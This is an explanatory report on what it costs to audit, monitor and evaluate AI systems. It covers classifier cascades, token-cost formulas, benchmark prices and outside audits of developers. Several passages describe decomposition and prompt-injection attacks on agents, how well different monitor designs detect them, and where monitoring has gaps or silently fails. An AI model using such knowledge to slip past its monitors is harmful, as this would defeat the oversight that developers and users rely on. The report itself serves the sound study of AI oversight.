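# The Cost of Auditing and Monitoring AI Systems, and Whether Continuous Auditing Is Affordable

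## What counts as an audit of an AI system, and what would make it affordable?

Developers and outsiders audit and monitor AI systems to check whether the systems behave safely and whether the companies behind them do what they claim to do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write text and computer code or operate other software. Every check takes computing power or people's time, so its cost limits how many checks anyone can make and how thorough they can be. Costs vary enormously because people use "audit" for activities of very different size.

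At the small end, software checks a single exchange between a user and a chatbot. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A classifier (a program that sorts text, here as harmful or harmless) that is very cheap to run screens every exchange. Exchanges that seem suspicious go to a stronger classifier, which reads the user's question and the model's answer together. This matters because an answer about "food flavorings" looks innocent on its own, even if the user told the model to use the phrase as code for chemical reagents. The check ends with a decision to let the answer through or refuse it, and no person needs to be involved.

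Testing a new model takes more work. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" version, let it read the model's raw chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers), and answered a questionnaire on risk. METR then ran the model on a set of software tasks and cautioned that the result depended heavily on choices in its own analysis. So the cost of such a test includes both computing and the hours people spend interpreting the runs.

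An outside audit of a whole developer is larger still. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose one that lasts months, the second of their four levels of assurance. The auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its release checklists and decision records, interview staff in several departments, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected such audits to become feasible in the first half of the year. Narrower reviews already exist. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists reviews of companies' risk assessments, including Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and development.

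Each of these is an audit event, meaning one completed check of any size that ends in a finding. The term is deliberately broad because it is meant as a unit to count and price.

### Monitoring, evaluation, verification and outside audit

Monitoring means checking a system's inputs, outputs or actions while people are using it, as Anthropic's classifiers do. Users determine what gets checked and when, so the number of audit events follows the traffic, and the developer cannot save the checks for a quiet month.

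Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that run them. For working out costs, it is more useful to define an evaluation narrowly, as a planned test of what a model can do, or tends to do, on tasks the tester has chosen. By choosing the tasks and the number of attempts, the tester largely sets the cost in advance.

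Verification, in the same paper, means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, a company might state how much computing power it used to train a model, and a verifier would check the figure. An evaluation can serve as verification when its purpose is to check a claim, as when outsiders rerun a company's test to see whether the published score was right. The cost of verifying depends heavily on how much the verifier is willing to trust. Comparing a document with a log is quick, but making sure that nobody has doctored the log takes longer.

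An outside audit combines evaluation and verification. People independent of the developer assess its safety claims and practices, with access to information the public does not have. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol had independent testers and non-public access, but it covered only one model, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the company as well as the model, though running a few more evaluations might be cheaper. They warn of what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the whole. For example, a developer may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the test, which makes the system riskier without changing the model. Or the public product may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. More tests of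 the public model would find neither problem. The argument seems sound, but it establishes only that someone has to look beyond the model, not who should do so or how often.

The auditor could be an employee. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine a department inside the company that reports to the board, as banks and listed firms have. Such a team already works within the company's security perimeter, which makes access to secret material easier. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit alone independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. However, internal and external audits take much the same work, and the same method of counting costs works for both.

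### Tokens, training and inference

A token is the unit of text that language models read and write, roughly a short word or part of one, and companies price the use of their models by the token. Training produces a model by having computers adjust its internal numbers over a very large body of data, and the developer pays for this before earning anything from the model. Inference is running the finished model, and its cost grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes.

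Many monitors are themselves language models, so running them adds an inference cost. A monitor that reads a long conversation from the beginning must process every token in it again. Anthropic's first-stage classifier avoids most of this expense by reusing calculations the monitored model already made while answering.

### Where continuous auditing comes from

The phrase "continuous auditing" comes from accounting and predates language models. Accountants traditionally examine a sample of records some time after the event, often once a year, because going through records by hand is slow. By the late 1980s, large companies had systems that processed transactions in real time and left no paper to sample. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) describes a response from AT&T Bell Laboratories, the Continuous Process Auditing System. It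 took key measurements from the company's large systems and displayed them on a workstation for internal auditors to explore. Its designers planned two phases. In the first, it would only take measurements, which put little extra load on the systems under audit. In the second, it would intervene in those systems, which was more intrusive but would let auditors check much more.

The idea spread among businesses. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in which half of the responding firms used some sort of continuous auditing technique, and most of the others planned to. "Some sort of" could include a wide range of techniques, and the figure doesn't show how much of each firm's business they covered.

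The accountants' aim carries over to AI quite well, because a finding loses value as the thing it describes changes. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit could report on a model that its developer has already replaced two or three times. For AI, "continuous" could mean at least three things, which lead to very different numbers of audit events.

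Continuous auditing can mean checking every interaction, in which case the number of checks equals the number of exchanges or agent actions and grows with use. It can mean checking every version of a model. Each change to the filters, standing instructions or tools around the model then has to count as a version, as well as each public release, or this is just auditing once a release. The number of checks depends on which changes are big enough to matter, and Brundage and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed answer. Or it can mean checking every day, for instance by giving the live system the same test questions each morning and looking for drift. That takes 365 checks a year, however many users the system has.

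Brundage and colleagues would audit the things that change fastest most often. They would examine governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, conduct a review after each new release or serious incident, and use automated tools to monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Only part of the auditing would then be continuous, so there is no single answer to whether continuous auditing is affordable.

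### The cost identity

The same simple sum covers all of these cases:

**total cost = fixed cost + (events × unit cost) + (flags × cost of human review)**

The fixed cost is what the auditor pays before the first check and regardless of how many follow. It covers building the monitor or writing the test tasks, secure facilities, maintenance, and oversight of the audit tools themselves. Gomez and colleagues mention the worry that automated audit tools need this oversight, which could in principle require an endless series of tools, each checking the one before. In practice someone stops at some point and accepts the remaining risk, but the budget should include the first round or two of oversight.

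In the middle term of the formula, the unit cost must be the cost of running one more audit event, excluding fixed costs and the review of flags. People normally quote a unit cost as the full cost of one event, including computing, labour and a share of fixed costs, so using that figure would count the fixed costs twice. The full unit cost is the total divided by the number of events.

A flag is a case that a check marks for a closer look. The number of flags depends on the check's recall (the share of real problems it catches), its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) and how common real problems are. Often a second, better program checks the flags before a person does. This sequence of checks is called a cascade. The more expensive check runs only on cases the cheaper one flagged, and people review only the cases that both flagged.

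Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service handles one million conversations a day. Its monitor costs $1,000 a day to build and maintain, plus a tenth of a cent per conversation to run, which adds another $1,000. It flags one conversation in 200, so people review 5,000 a day at $2 each, or $10,000. The total is $12,000 a day, or 1.2 cents per conversation. If the developer switches to a monitor that costs twice as much to run but flags a tenth as many conversations, computing rises to $2,000, review falls to $1,000, and the total drops to $4,000. A developer that compared only computing costs would choose the first monitor, even though it costs three times as much overall.

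The cost breakdown is quite different for an outside audit. There may be one event a year, and nearly all of its cost is skilled labour. Separating the "event" from the "human review" hardly matters because people do both.

### What a fixed budget buys

An auditor with a fixed budget can spend it on four things, and more of one generally means less of another.

Coverage is the share of interactions, models or processes that receive any check. OpenAI monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company, and according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, less than 0.1% of their traffic still escapes the monitor, mainly in custom or local setups. Closing a gap like that presumably takes engineering work on each setup, so the expense would be a fixed cost that depends little on the number of extra events.

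Frequency is how often the same thing is rechecked. Depth is how much of it each check examines, and how closely. A monitor can read only a model's final answer, or read it in the context of the full conversation, as the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* do. OpenAI's monitor also reads the agent's chain of thought and tool use. An outside auditor gains depth by seeing internal records and talking to staff.

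For these three the trade-off is plain multiplication. If there are *M* things to check, the auditor covers a share *c* of them, returns *f* times a year and spends *k* on each check (counting any flags it raises), then the yearly cost is

**total = fixed cost + *M* × *c* × *f* × *k***

With the total fixed, doubling *f* means halving *c* or *k*. A team with 1,200 hours a year and twelve systems can give each system 100 hours once a year or 25 hours every quarter, or it can give only four systems 75 hours each every quarter. The best choice depends on how fast the systems change and what a shallow check would miss. Gomez and colleagues judge that checks of the model itself go out of date fastest and cost the most, whereas checks of governance are cheap and stay valid for longer. They base this on how such audits work, not on measured costs. If they are right, the most expensive checks also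 need repeating most often, which would strain a tight budget.

Delay, the time between an event and the finding about it, also affects the cost, although it is not in the formula. A classifier that must check an answer before the user sees it needs enough computing capacity for the busiest minute of the day. If the developer can wait until night, the same checks can run on machines that would otherwise be idle, but users will already have seen any harmful answers. Audits done by people are usually less thorough when they are faster. The rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks and provide only limited assurance.

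### Three tests of affordability

Judging whether an audit is affordable requires comparing its dollar cost with something else, and no single comparison suits every kind of audit.

For checks on every interaction, the natural measure is monitoring overhead, which is the computing cost of monitoring as a percentage of the cost of running the monitored model. If a day's inference costs $100 and the monitor adds $5, the overhead is 5 percent. Anthropic states the cost of its classifiers this way. The percentage stays roughly constant as traffic grows, because both costs grow together. However, it depends on the monitored model, since the same monitor adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. It also leaves out the cost of reviewers, which made up most of the total in the invented example above.

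The cost of evaluations and outside audits should be compared with the developer's development budget, meaning what it spends on training runs, experiments and research staff. The customer inference bill is a less suitable comparison because these checks happen once per version or once per year, however many people use the product, and a model still in development has no customers. A cost that is trivial relative to the development budget can still be far more than a small non-profit evaluator can afford, so it matters who pays. Brundage and colleagues also warn that if only some developers submit to audits, the responsible ones bear a cost that their rivals avoid.

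The last test is whether enough qualified people are available, because without them an audit that is cheap by both financial measures may still not happen. Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small and note that many hold shares in the companies that need auditing, so strict independence rules would shrink it further. Whether the pool is large enough depends, they write, on the number of clients and audits and on how broad and deep each audit is. Higher pay can draw people from elsewhere, but it cannot produce experienced auditors within a few months. The same limit applies to monitoring when flags arrive faster than competent reviewers can read them. It also applies inside the audited company. Gomez and colleagues observe that each additional audit brings more interviews and document requests, which take engineers and safety staff away from the work the audit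 is supposed to protect.

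## How is the cost of one automated check calculated?

Providers of language models charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. In May 2026, Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.7 was $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used these prices to calculate the cost of their checks in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, and the worked examples below use them too.

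### The token-cost formula

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for the cost of checking one transcript. In words, it is:

**cost = (input price × tokens read) + (output price × tokens written × repeats)**

"Tokens read" counts a token every time the monitor reads it, so a message read three times counts three times. "Tokens written" covers the short explanation and the score that the monitor produces for each judgement. "Repeats" is the number of times the monitor makes the same judgement. Pramod and colleagues mostly averaged five judgements, because a model's answers vary between attempts and an average varies less.

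At Opus 4.7 prices, a monitor that reads a 40,000-token transcript and writes a 200-token verdict costs 20 cents for the reading and half a cent for the writing. Five verdicts cost only 22.5 cents in total if the provider lets the model read the text once and write several answers. Pramod and colleagues could do this with the models they ran on their own machines, but the commercial models they used returned one answer per request. Getting five verdicts from those models would require sending the transcript five times, which would cost just over a dollar at the same prices.

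A second check by a different model also costs more than a repeat check by the same model, because each model has to read the transcript for itself. It may still be worth the money. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Koran and colleagues in which combining three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as combining three copies of one monitor.

Customers pay list prices, but a developer that runs a monitor on its own machines pays for hardware and electricity. Its cost per token is the hourly cost of a machine divided by the number of tokens the machine processes in an hour. For example, a hypothetical machine that costs $3 an hour and processes 5,000 tokens a second would process 18 million tokens an hour, at about 17 cents per million. If the machine is idle half the time, the cost per token doubles. Outsiders generally can't see these figures and have to start from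 list prices, which probably overstate what a developer spends on checking its own traffic.

### Reading once and rereading

The biggest influence on the number of tokens read is how often the monitor looks. Take a conversation of *N* messages with *L* tokens each. A monitor that waits until the end and reads everything once reads *N* × *L* tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every new message reads *L* tokens the first time, 2*L* the second time, and so on up to *N* × *L*. The sum is:

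**tokens read = *L* × (1 + 2 + … + *N*) = *L* × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2**

A conversation of 20 messages, each 2,000 tokens long, takes 40,000 tokens to read once and 420,000 to reread in full after every new message. At 40 messages, one reading doubles to 80,000 tokens, while rereading almost quadruples to 1.64 million.

Caching avoids most of this expense. The provider can store the intermediate results a model produces while reading a text. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses those results and the provider charges less for that text, a tenth of the normal price for Opus 4.7. In the example, the monitor reads 40,000 tokens for the first time at full price and rereads 380,000 at a tenth, so the input costs as much as 78,000 tokens at full price. But the provider charges extra to store text. The first read costs 1.25 times the normal input price if the provider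 keeps the text for five minutes, which raises the total to the equivalent of 88,000 tokens, and twice the normal price if it keeps the text for an hour, which raises the total to 118,000.

| How the monitor reads 20 messages of 2,000 tokens | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 40,000 | 40,000 | $0.20 |
| After every fifth message, no caching | 100,000 | 100,000 | $0.50 |
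| After every second message, no caching | 220,000 | 220,000 | $1.10 |
| After every message, no caching | 420,000 | 420,000 | $2.10 |
| After every message, cached, ignoring the storage charge | 420,000 | 78,000 | $0.39 |
| After every message, cached for five minutes at a time | 420,000 | 88,000 | $0.44 |

The price for five-minute storage suits an agent that acts every few seconds. If a person takes half an hour to reply, the monitor must either use hour-long storage or reread the conversation at full price.

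Caching lowers the cost of reading, so writing makes up a larger share of the total. A monitor that writes five 200-token verdicts after each of the 20 messages produces 20,000 tokens, which cost 50 cents, more than the cached reading.

Pramod and colleagues caution that the cost gap between reading a conversation once and rereading it is usually smaller in practice than in the formula, because real monitors skip some messages and real messages differ in length. Even the cheapest option in the table is expensive at scale. If the service in the earlier example had a million conversations of this length every day, reading each one once with Opus 4.7 would cost $200,000 a day, which is why a cascade starts with a much cheaper check.

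### Long agent runs

Agents are more expensive to check because their transcripts are so long. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models as coding agents on 500 real software problems. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Most of the cost came from reading input, even with caching, because the agent received its whole history again in every round. The cost was also hard to predict. When the same agent attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. The cost of having a monitor read those runs will be equally hard to predict.

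Monitors that judge every step can also reread earlier steps on each call. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a monitor that watches for an agent gradually drifting from the user's task. Before the run starts, a language model lists what the task requires. The monitor then makes about one model call per step, and each call includes the task, the earlier steps, the new step and the monitor's notes on progress. Ordinary code turns the model's answers into scores and decides whether to intervene, which adds almost nothing to the cost.

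Suppose such a design monitors a run of 100 steps with 1,000 tokens each. Reading the run once costs 50 cents. Rereading everything so far at each step takes 5.05 million tokens and costs $25.25 without caching, or about $3.10 with it. Caching makes each rereading cheaper, but the number of tokens to reread still grows with the square of the run's length. The monitor could instead read each new step with a 2,000-token summary of the earlier ones. This would take 300,000 tokens and cost $1.50, plus the cost of writing the summaries, but the monitor would miss anything the summaries left out.

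These sums also roughly indicate the monitoring overhead. An agent that receives its full history in every round reads about as much as a monitor that follows it step by step. If both use equally expensive models, monitoring adds close to 100 percent to the cost of the run. Pramod and colleagues note that token prices differ by roughly a factor of ten between larger and smaller models, so a small monitor watching a large agent might add about 10 percent.

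### What more tokens buy

Whether the extra reading is worth paying for depends on how many more problems it catches. Pramod and colleagues tested this on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, in which a language model wrote most of the agents' messages and simulated the results of their actions. The transcripts included two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. In a prompt injection attack, something the agent reads, such as an email, contains a malicious instruction.

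The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. With Google's small open model Gemma 4 as the monitor, three designs compare as follows:

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection |
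|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's current message | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The whole conversation, at each agent message; judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| The whole conversation, at every message; judges the intent of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.521 |

In the second design, rereading raised recall from 78 to 94 percent on decomposition attacks and from 82 to almost 100 percent on injection attacks, at a false positive rate of at most 10 percent. The third design read the most but was nearly useless against injection attacks. Every injection transcript contained the malicious instruction, and the monitor gave high scores even to harmless transcripts in which the agent ignored it. Asking about the agent's latest action solved this problem and required fewer readings.

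Longer written reasoning added to the cost of a check but did little to improve detection. Pramod and colleagues compared a plain version of each of four families of prompts with one that asked the monitor to reason step by step before scoring. With Gemma 4, the reasoning made the output 49 to 80 times as long and raised AUC on decomposition attacks by 0.013 to 0.036. With Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, it made the output 38 to 113 times as long and lowered AUC slightly in all four families.

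Using a cheaper model worked for one kind of attack. The researchers tried several sizes of the related model Qwen3.5, from 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) down to 2 billion. Against decomposition, both designs that reread the conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even at the smallest size. Against injection, the AUC of the design that judges the agent's actions fell from 0.98 to 0.81. A developer that tested its cheap monitor only on decomposition would miss this drop and misjudge what it had saved.

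Rereading during the conversation may also let the developer stop the harm. Stolen data can't be recovered once the agent has sent it. The monitor that judged the agent's actions gave its first alert between the first harmful step and the completion of the attack in 95 percent of injection cases, but in only 43 percent of decomposition cases, where most of the other alerts came too early. All the monitors scored the conversation as it unfolded, so the experiment doesn't show how much detection a developer would lose by reading once at the end.

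He and colleagues found stronger evidence that it is worth paying for a monitor to read more than the current step. They tested transcripts in which an intruder uses only legitimate tools, so every step looks normal when read alone. Across nine measures of single steps and three models, the best combination reached an AUC of 0.73. When small models instead scored whole runs on whether the agent had kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence, AUC rose to between 0.97 and 0.99. Some of the improvement may come from better questions, since the two methods differed in what they asked as well as in how much the models read. Still, when the attacker is careful, the money saved by reading only single steps is probably not worth the attacks missed.

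### Measured costs of complete checks

The formula gives the cost of a single model call or a series of similar calls. Many automated checks are less regular because an agent decides which files to open and when to stop. The cost of these checks is easier to find by running them and reading the bill.

Wang and colleagues estimated this cost for an agent that audits benchmarks, the sets of test tasks used to compare models. For each task, the agent reads the instructions, reference answer and grading code and looks for faults, such as a test that rejects correct solutions. They ran it with Opus 4.7 on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, then priced the tokens used in ten randomly chosen audits from each of six benchmarks. The average cost per task ranged from 40 cents for a benchmark of questions about images to 80 cents for one in which agents operate a desktop computer, with an overall mean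 of about 60 cents. At that rate, the whole study would have cost about $20,000, if the six benchmarks are typical of the rest.

A typical audit reads between 100,000 and 600,000 tokens from the cache and stores a few tens of thousands there. On the harder benchmarks, it also writes about 10,000 tokens of output. In round numbers, reading 300,000 cached tokens costs 15 cents, storing 30,000 costs 19 cents and writing 10,000 costs 25 cents. The total is 59 cents, close to the 60-cent figure. Without caching, the same audit would cost about $1.90.

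Each useful finding costs more than the 60 cents spent auditing a task. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7 percent of tasks, or about $2.30 per flagged task. Reviewers examined 56 of the major faults and fully agreed with 73 percent. If that rate holds generally, each sound finding costs a little over $3, not counting the reviewers' pay. The 60 cents covers only the simpler version of the audit, which reads the task's files. A version that also reads records of agents attempting the task flagged more tasks with major faults, but it has to read more text.

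A medical example has a similar price but involves a very different amount of work. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes an agent that audits image classifiers, such as those that look for skin cancer in photographs. The agent asks the user where the classifier will be used. Two copies of a language model then debate which performance measures to apply and which disturbances to simulate, such as poor lighting or a different scanner. The agent runs hundreds of tests on altered images and writes a report. In one audit, modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas caught by a prize-winning classifier from 59 to 47 percent.

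A typical audit used 75,000 input and 10,000 output tokens of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and took five to ten minutes on a laptop. Kuhn and Buettner give the cost as under 50 cents in one place and as a median of 50 cents in another. At Opus 4.7 prices, the same tokens would cost about 63 cents without caching. These figures don't apply to audits of large language models. The image classifiers in these audits were small enough to run hundreds of tests on the laptop at no added charge, but an auditor who gave a large language model hundreds of long tasks would have to pay for every answer.

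### What the figures leave out

These are all computing costs for checks that already work, so they leave out the fixed cost of building a monitor and testing whether it can be trusted. Wang and colleagues reviewed 111 sampled findings by hand and also compared the agent's results with faults that others had found independently. If each review took 15 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour (an invented rate), the manual review alone would cost about $2,800, as much as 4,600 automated audits.

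Validation also has to continue after the first version, because monitors sometimes fail without any visible error. When Pramod and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 with its default settings, it reached its output token limit during preliminary reasoning, before giving a score, and the software recorded the lowest score each time. AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, while the output per transcript rose from 3,900 to 13,900 tokens, so the monitor became more expensive even as it stopped working. The researchers suggest a free check, which is to count how many different scores a monitor produces. In this case, the count dropped from 303 to 10.

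Storing plain text probably costs little. At roughly four characters per token, a 40,000-token transcript takes up about 160 kilobytes. Agent runs can take far more space if the auditor also keeps the files and software the agent worked with, which a later investigation may need.

Protecting privacy could cost more than the check itself. A monitor reads what users write, so the operator has to control who sees the transcripts and how long they are kept. If a language model removes personal details first, it has to write out a clean copy. For the 40,000-token transcript, that costs a dollar at Opus 4.7 prices, five times as much as reading it. Kuhn and Buettner mention running a local model instead, so that no data leaves the institution, but then the institution has to pay for the machines even when they are idle.

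The token bill doesn't include waiting time or the review of flags. If an agent waits three seconds for a monitor's approval at each of 100 steps, the run takes five minutes longer. Reviewing flags can easily cost more than the computing, as it did in the earlier example.

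## What does it cost to evaluate a new model, and is that cost rising?

One evaluation of a new model can cost a few dollars or more than $10,000, depending mostly on what the testers ask it to do. In a question-and-answer test, the model gives one short answer per question. In an agent test, it gets tools and a job, such as repairing a program or filling in a form on a website, and a single attempt may take dozens of steps. The costs add up in the same way for both:

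**cost of an evaluation = task writing + human baseline + tasks × attempts × (model run + grading)**

Testers pay once to write the tasks and the rules for marking them. They also pay once for a human baseline, in which people attempt the same tasks so that testers can compare the model's score with human scores. Testers can spread both costs over every model they test, but they pay for runs and grading again for each model.

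*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 Hugging Face post by a group of evaluation researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, collects published prices for many tests. The table gives some of these prices. The low figure for GAIA comes from *GAIA Benchmark*, that test's public results page.

| Test | What the model has to do | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 problems in real software | $4 to $1,600 |
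| Online Mind2Web | Complete 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | Answer 165 questions that require web searches and other tools | $5 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

### Model runs

The best public accounts of what agent testing costs come from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, where a run is one attempt at one task. That is about $1.84 per run, but costs varied widely between benchmarks. Running a model on the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, while the most expensive averaged over $450. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about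 $20,000.

Much of the variation comes from the scaffold, the program that gives a model instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it. In the $2,829 GAIA run, OpenAI's o3 used a general-purpose scaffold and answered 28 percent of the questions correctly, at about $17 per question, according to the leaderboard's page *o3 Medium (April 2025)*. With a scaffold designed for web research, the same model answered 33 percent correctly for $136 in total. The choice of model affects the cost even more. DeepSeek V3, a cheap Chinese model, answered 36 percent correctly with the same general-purpose scaffold for $4.97.

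Hugging Face reports that a later study, which cost $22,000 in total, found a 33-fold difference in cost between setups given identical tasks. The study combined five agents with three models on six benchmarks (*General Agent Evaluation*). The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 (Exgentic, *Open Agent Leaderboard Data*). The coalition's post attributes the spread to scaffolds, but some of it may come from differences in the models' prices. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, gives other evidence that scaffolds matter, citing research in which the same model cost substantially different amounts with different scaffolds, even when its success rates were close.

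An evaluator therefore can't budget from a model's token price alone and would do better to run a few tasks first. Finding the most a model can do may also require testing several scaffolds, because neither the cheapest nor the most expensive can be assumed to perform best. Each scaffold adds the cost of another set of runs.

Ordinary coding tasks have become fairly cheap to run. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that four recent setups cost between 10 and 55 cents per task on a set of 300 tasks, or between $31 and $166 for one pass through the set. The cheapest setup solved 66 percent of the tasks, and the best solved 77 percent at 52 cents per task.

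### Grading, task writing and human baselines

A program can often grade a coding task by running tests on the result. Grading is harder when the task is to reproduce a research paper, as in OpenAI's PaperBench, where an agent has to write all the code and run the experiments. *PaperBench* (2025) puts the cost of one 12-hour attempt at one paper at $400 with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading by a second model, o3-mini, costs $66 a paper, or $1,320 in total, which brings the sum to $9,320. Renting the graphics processor that each attempt needs would add $360 at Hugging Face's rate of $1.50 an hour, so the coalition's figure of about $9,500 is a fair estimate.

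The grading costs so much because the 20 papers have 8,316 separate marking criteria in total, and the grader rereads the paper, the marking scheme and the relevant files for each one. This uses about 50 million tokens per paper. The same kind of rereading made frequent monitoring expensive.

A more expensive grader did not help much. Measured against human graders on a set of partly finished replications, the o3-mini grader was 83 percent accurate. Using o1 instead raised accuracy to 84 percent but cost $830 a paper, so grading one evaluation would cost $16,600, twice as much as the runs. The cheapest grader cost $8 a paper but was only 63 percent accurate, compared with 48 percent for random guessing.

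Expert human graders needed tens of hours per paper. If each paper took 20 hours at $100 an hour (both invented figures), grading a single evaluation of 20 papers would cost $40,000.

Writing the marking schemes also took many tens of hours per paper. OpenAI's staff drafted each scheme and revised it with one of the paper's authors. At 50 hours a paper and the same invented wage, the 20 schemes would cost $100,000. If testers used them to evaluate ten models, each model's share would be $10,000, slightly more than the cost of its runs and grading.

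Language models can do some of this work. *SecProbe* (2026) uses a small OpenAI model to build cybersecurity tasks from real software, at about 64 cents each. At that rate, a set of 353 tasks would cost about $226. Running nine models on all of them once, with two scaffolds, would cost about $5,000, so running the tests now costs far more than writing them. However, the 64 cents covers only the model's work. Someone still has to check whether the tasks are sound, for instance with an automated audit like Wang and colleagues'. PaperBench reports that the models available in 2025 could not reliably write a complete marking scheme.

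For its human baseline, PaperBench recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, working part-time for a week, and the best of the three continued for up to three more weeks. *PaperBench* doesn't give the cost, but we can roughly estimate the cost of the human baseline for RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering. Experts made 71 attempts at its tasks, with up to eight hours for each, for a total of up to 568 hours, or $56,800 at $100 an hour. By comparison, Hugging Face puts the computing for one pass through the seven tasks at between $140 and $840, excluding the cost of the agent's own model.

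### Repeated runs

All the prices so far are for one attempt per task, which leaves a lot to chance. Suppose a model answers half of GAIA's 165 questions correctly. If the questions are a fair sample of similar ones, the standard error of the score (the usual measure of how far chance moves it) is:

**√(0.5 × 0.5 / 165) ≈ 3.9 percentage points**

The 95 percent range then extends almost eight points in each direction. Halving it takes four times as many questions. Repeating the same questions helps less, because it averages out the model's variation between attempts but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the testers' choice of questions.

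Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to test one combination of model and scaffold that scored 40 percent on Online Mind2Web, and $171 to test another that scored 42 percent. The ninefold difference in cost is clearly real, but with 300 tasks, chance could easily produce the two-point difference in scores.

A model's answers can vary even when testers try to remove all randomness. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same 200 maths problems twice to an unchanged model, Qwen3-8B, set to always choose the most likely next token. Between 4.5 and 8 percent of its results still switched between right and wrong. Most switches happened because the provider's computers process many requests together, which slightly alters the calculations. When the researchers sent one request at a time, 2 percent still switched. They solved the problem by taking 128 answers per question, and the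 control for this error cost $27. The same number of repeats on PaperBench would cost about $1.2 million.

Eight runs are more realistic than one. Hugging Face calculates that repeating the whole leaderboard study eight times would cost about $320,000, and that eight PaperBench evaluations of one agent would cost more than $75,000. The repeats add information because a single run can't show whether a model always solves the same 60 percent of tasks or has a 60 percent chance on every task. On a customer service test cited in the post, success fell from 60 percent in a single run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed in all eight.

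### Why question-and-answer tests shrink and agent tests don't

Testers can often remove most of a question-and-answer test without changing the result much. HELM, a large Stanford test suite from 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. A 2023 study by Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM could rank models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. At that rate, comparing all 30 models would have cost between $500 and $1,000. Another project cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2 percent.

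This works because most of the questions are redundant. If every model answers a question correctly, or none does, it doesn't help show which model is better. Many of the other questions separate the same strong models from the same weak ones. Researchers can use earlier results to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates models, then keep only the most informative ones.

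Agent tests have fewer tasks to cut. PaperBench has 20 and SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50, so a hundredfold cut would leave less than one task. Each task is also a long run whose result may vary between attempts, and with fewer tasks, each chance result affects the score more. Testers would then need more attempts per task, which would offset part of the saving. The best method in the coalition's post keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved 30 to 70 percent of the time, which reduces the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. It would cut the cost of the $40,000 study to between $11,000 and $20,000, but running each task eight times would raise the total to at least $91,000.

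There is no general way to shorten tests in which the agent trains its own models. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours for each of its 75 competitions and mainly tests how the agent uses that time. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it, at about $4,200 per evaluation. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the cheaper version is a poor substitute.

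For safety testing, even the 2-to-3.5-fold saving is doubtful. These methods are designed to rank models correctly, but a safety evaluator usually wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all. The tasks that matter most for that are the ones no earlier model could solve, which a filter based on earlier success rates would discard.

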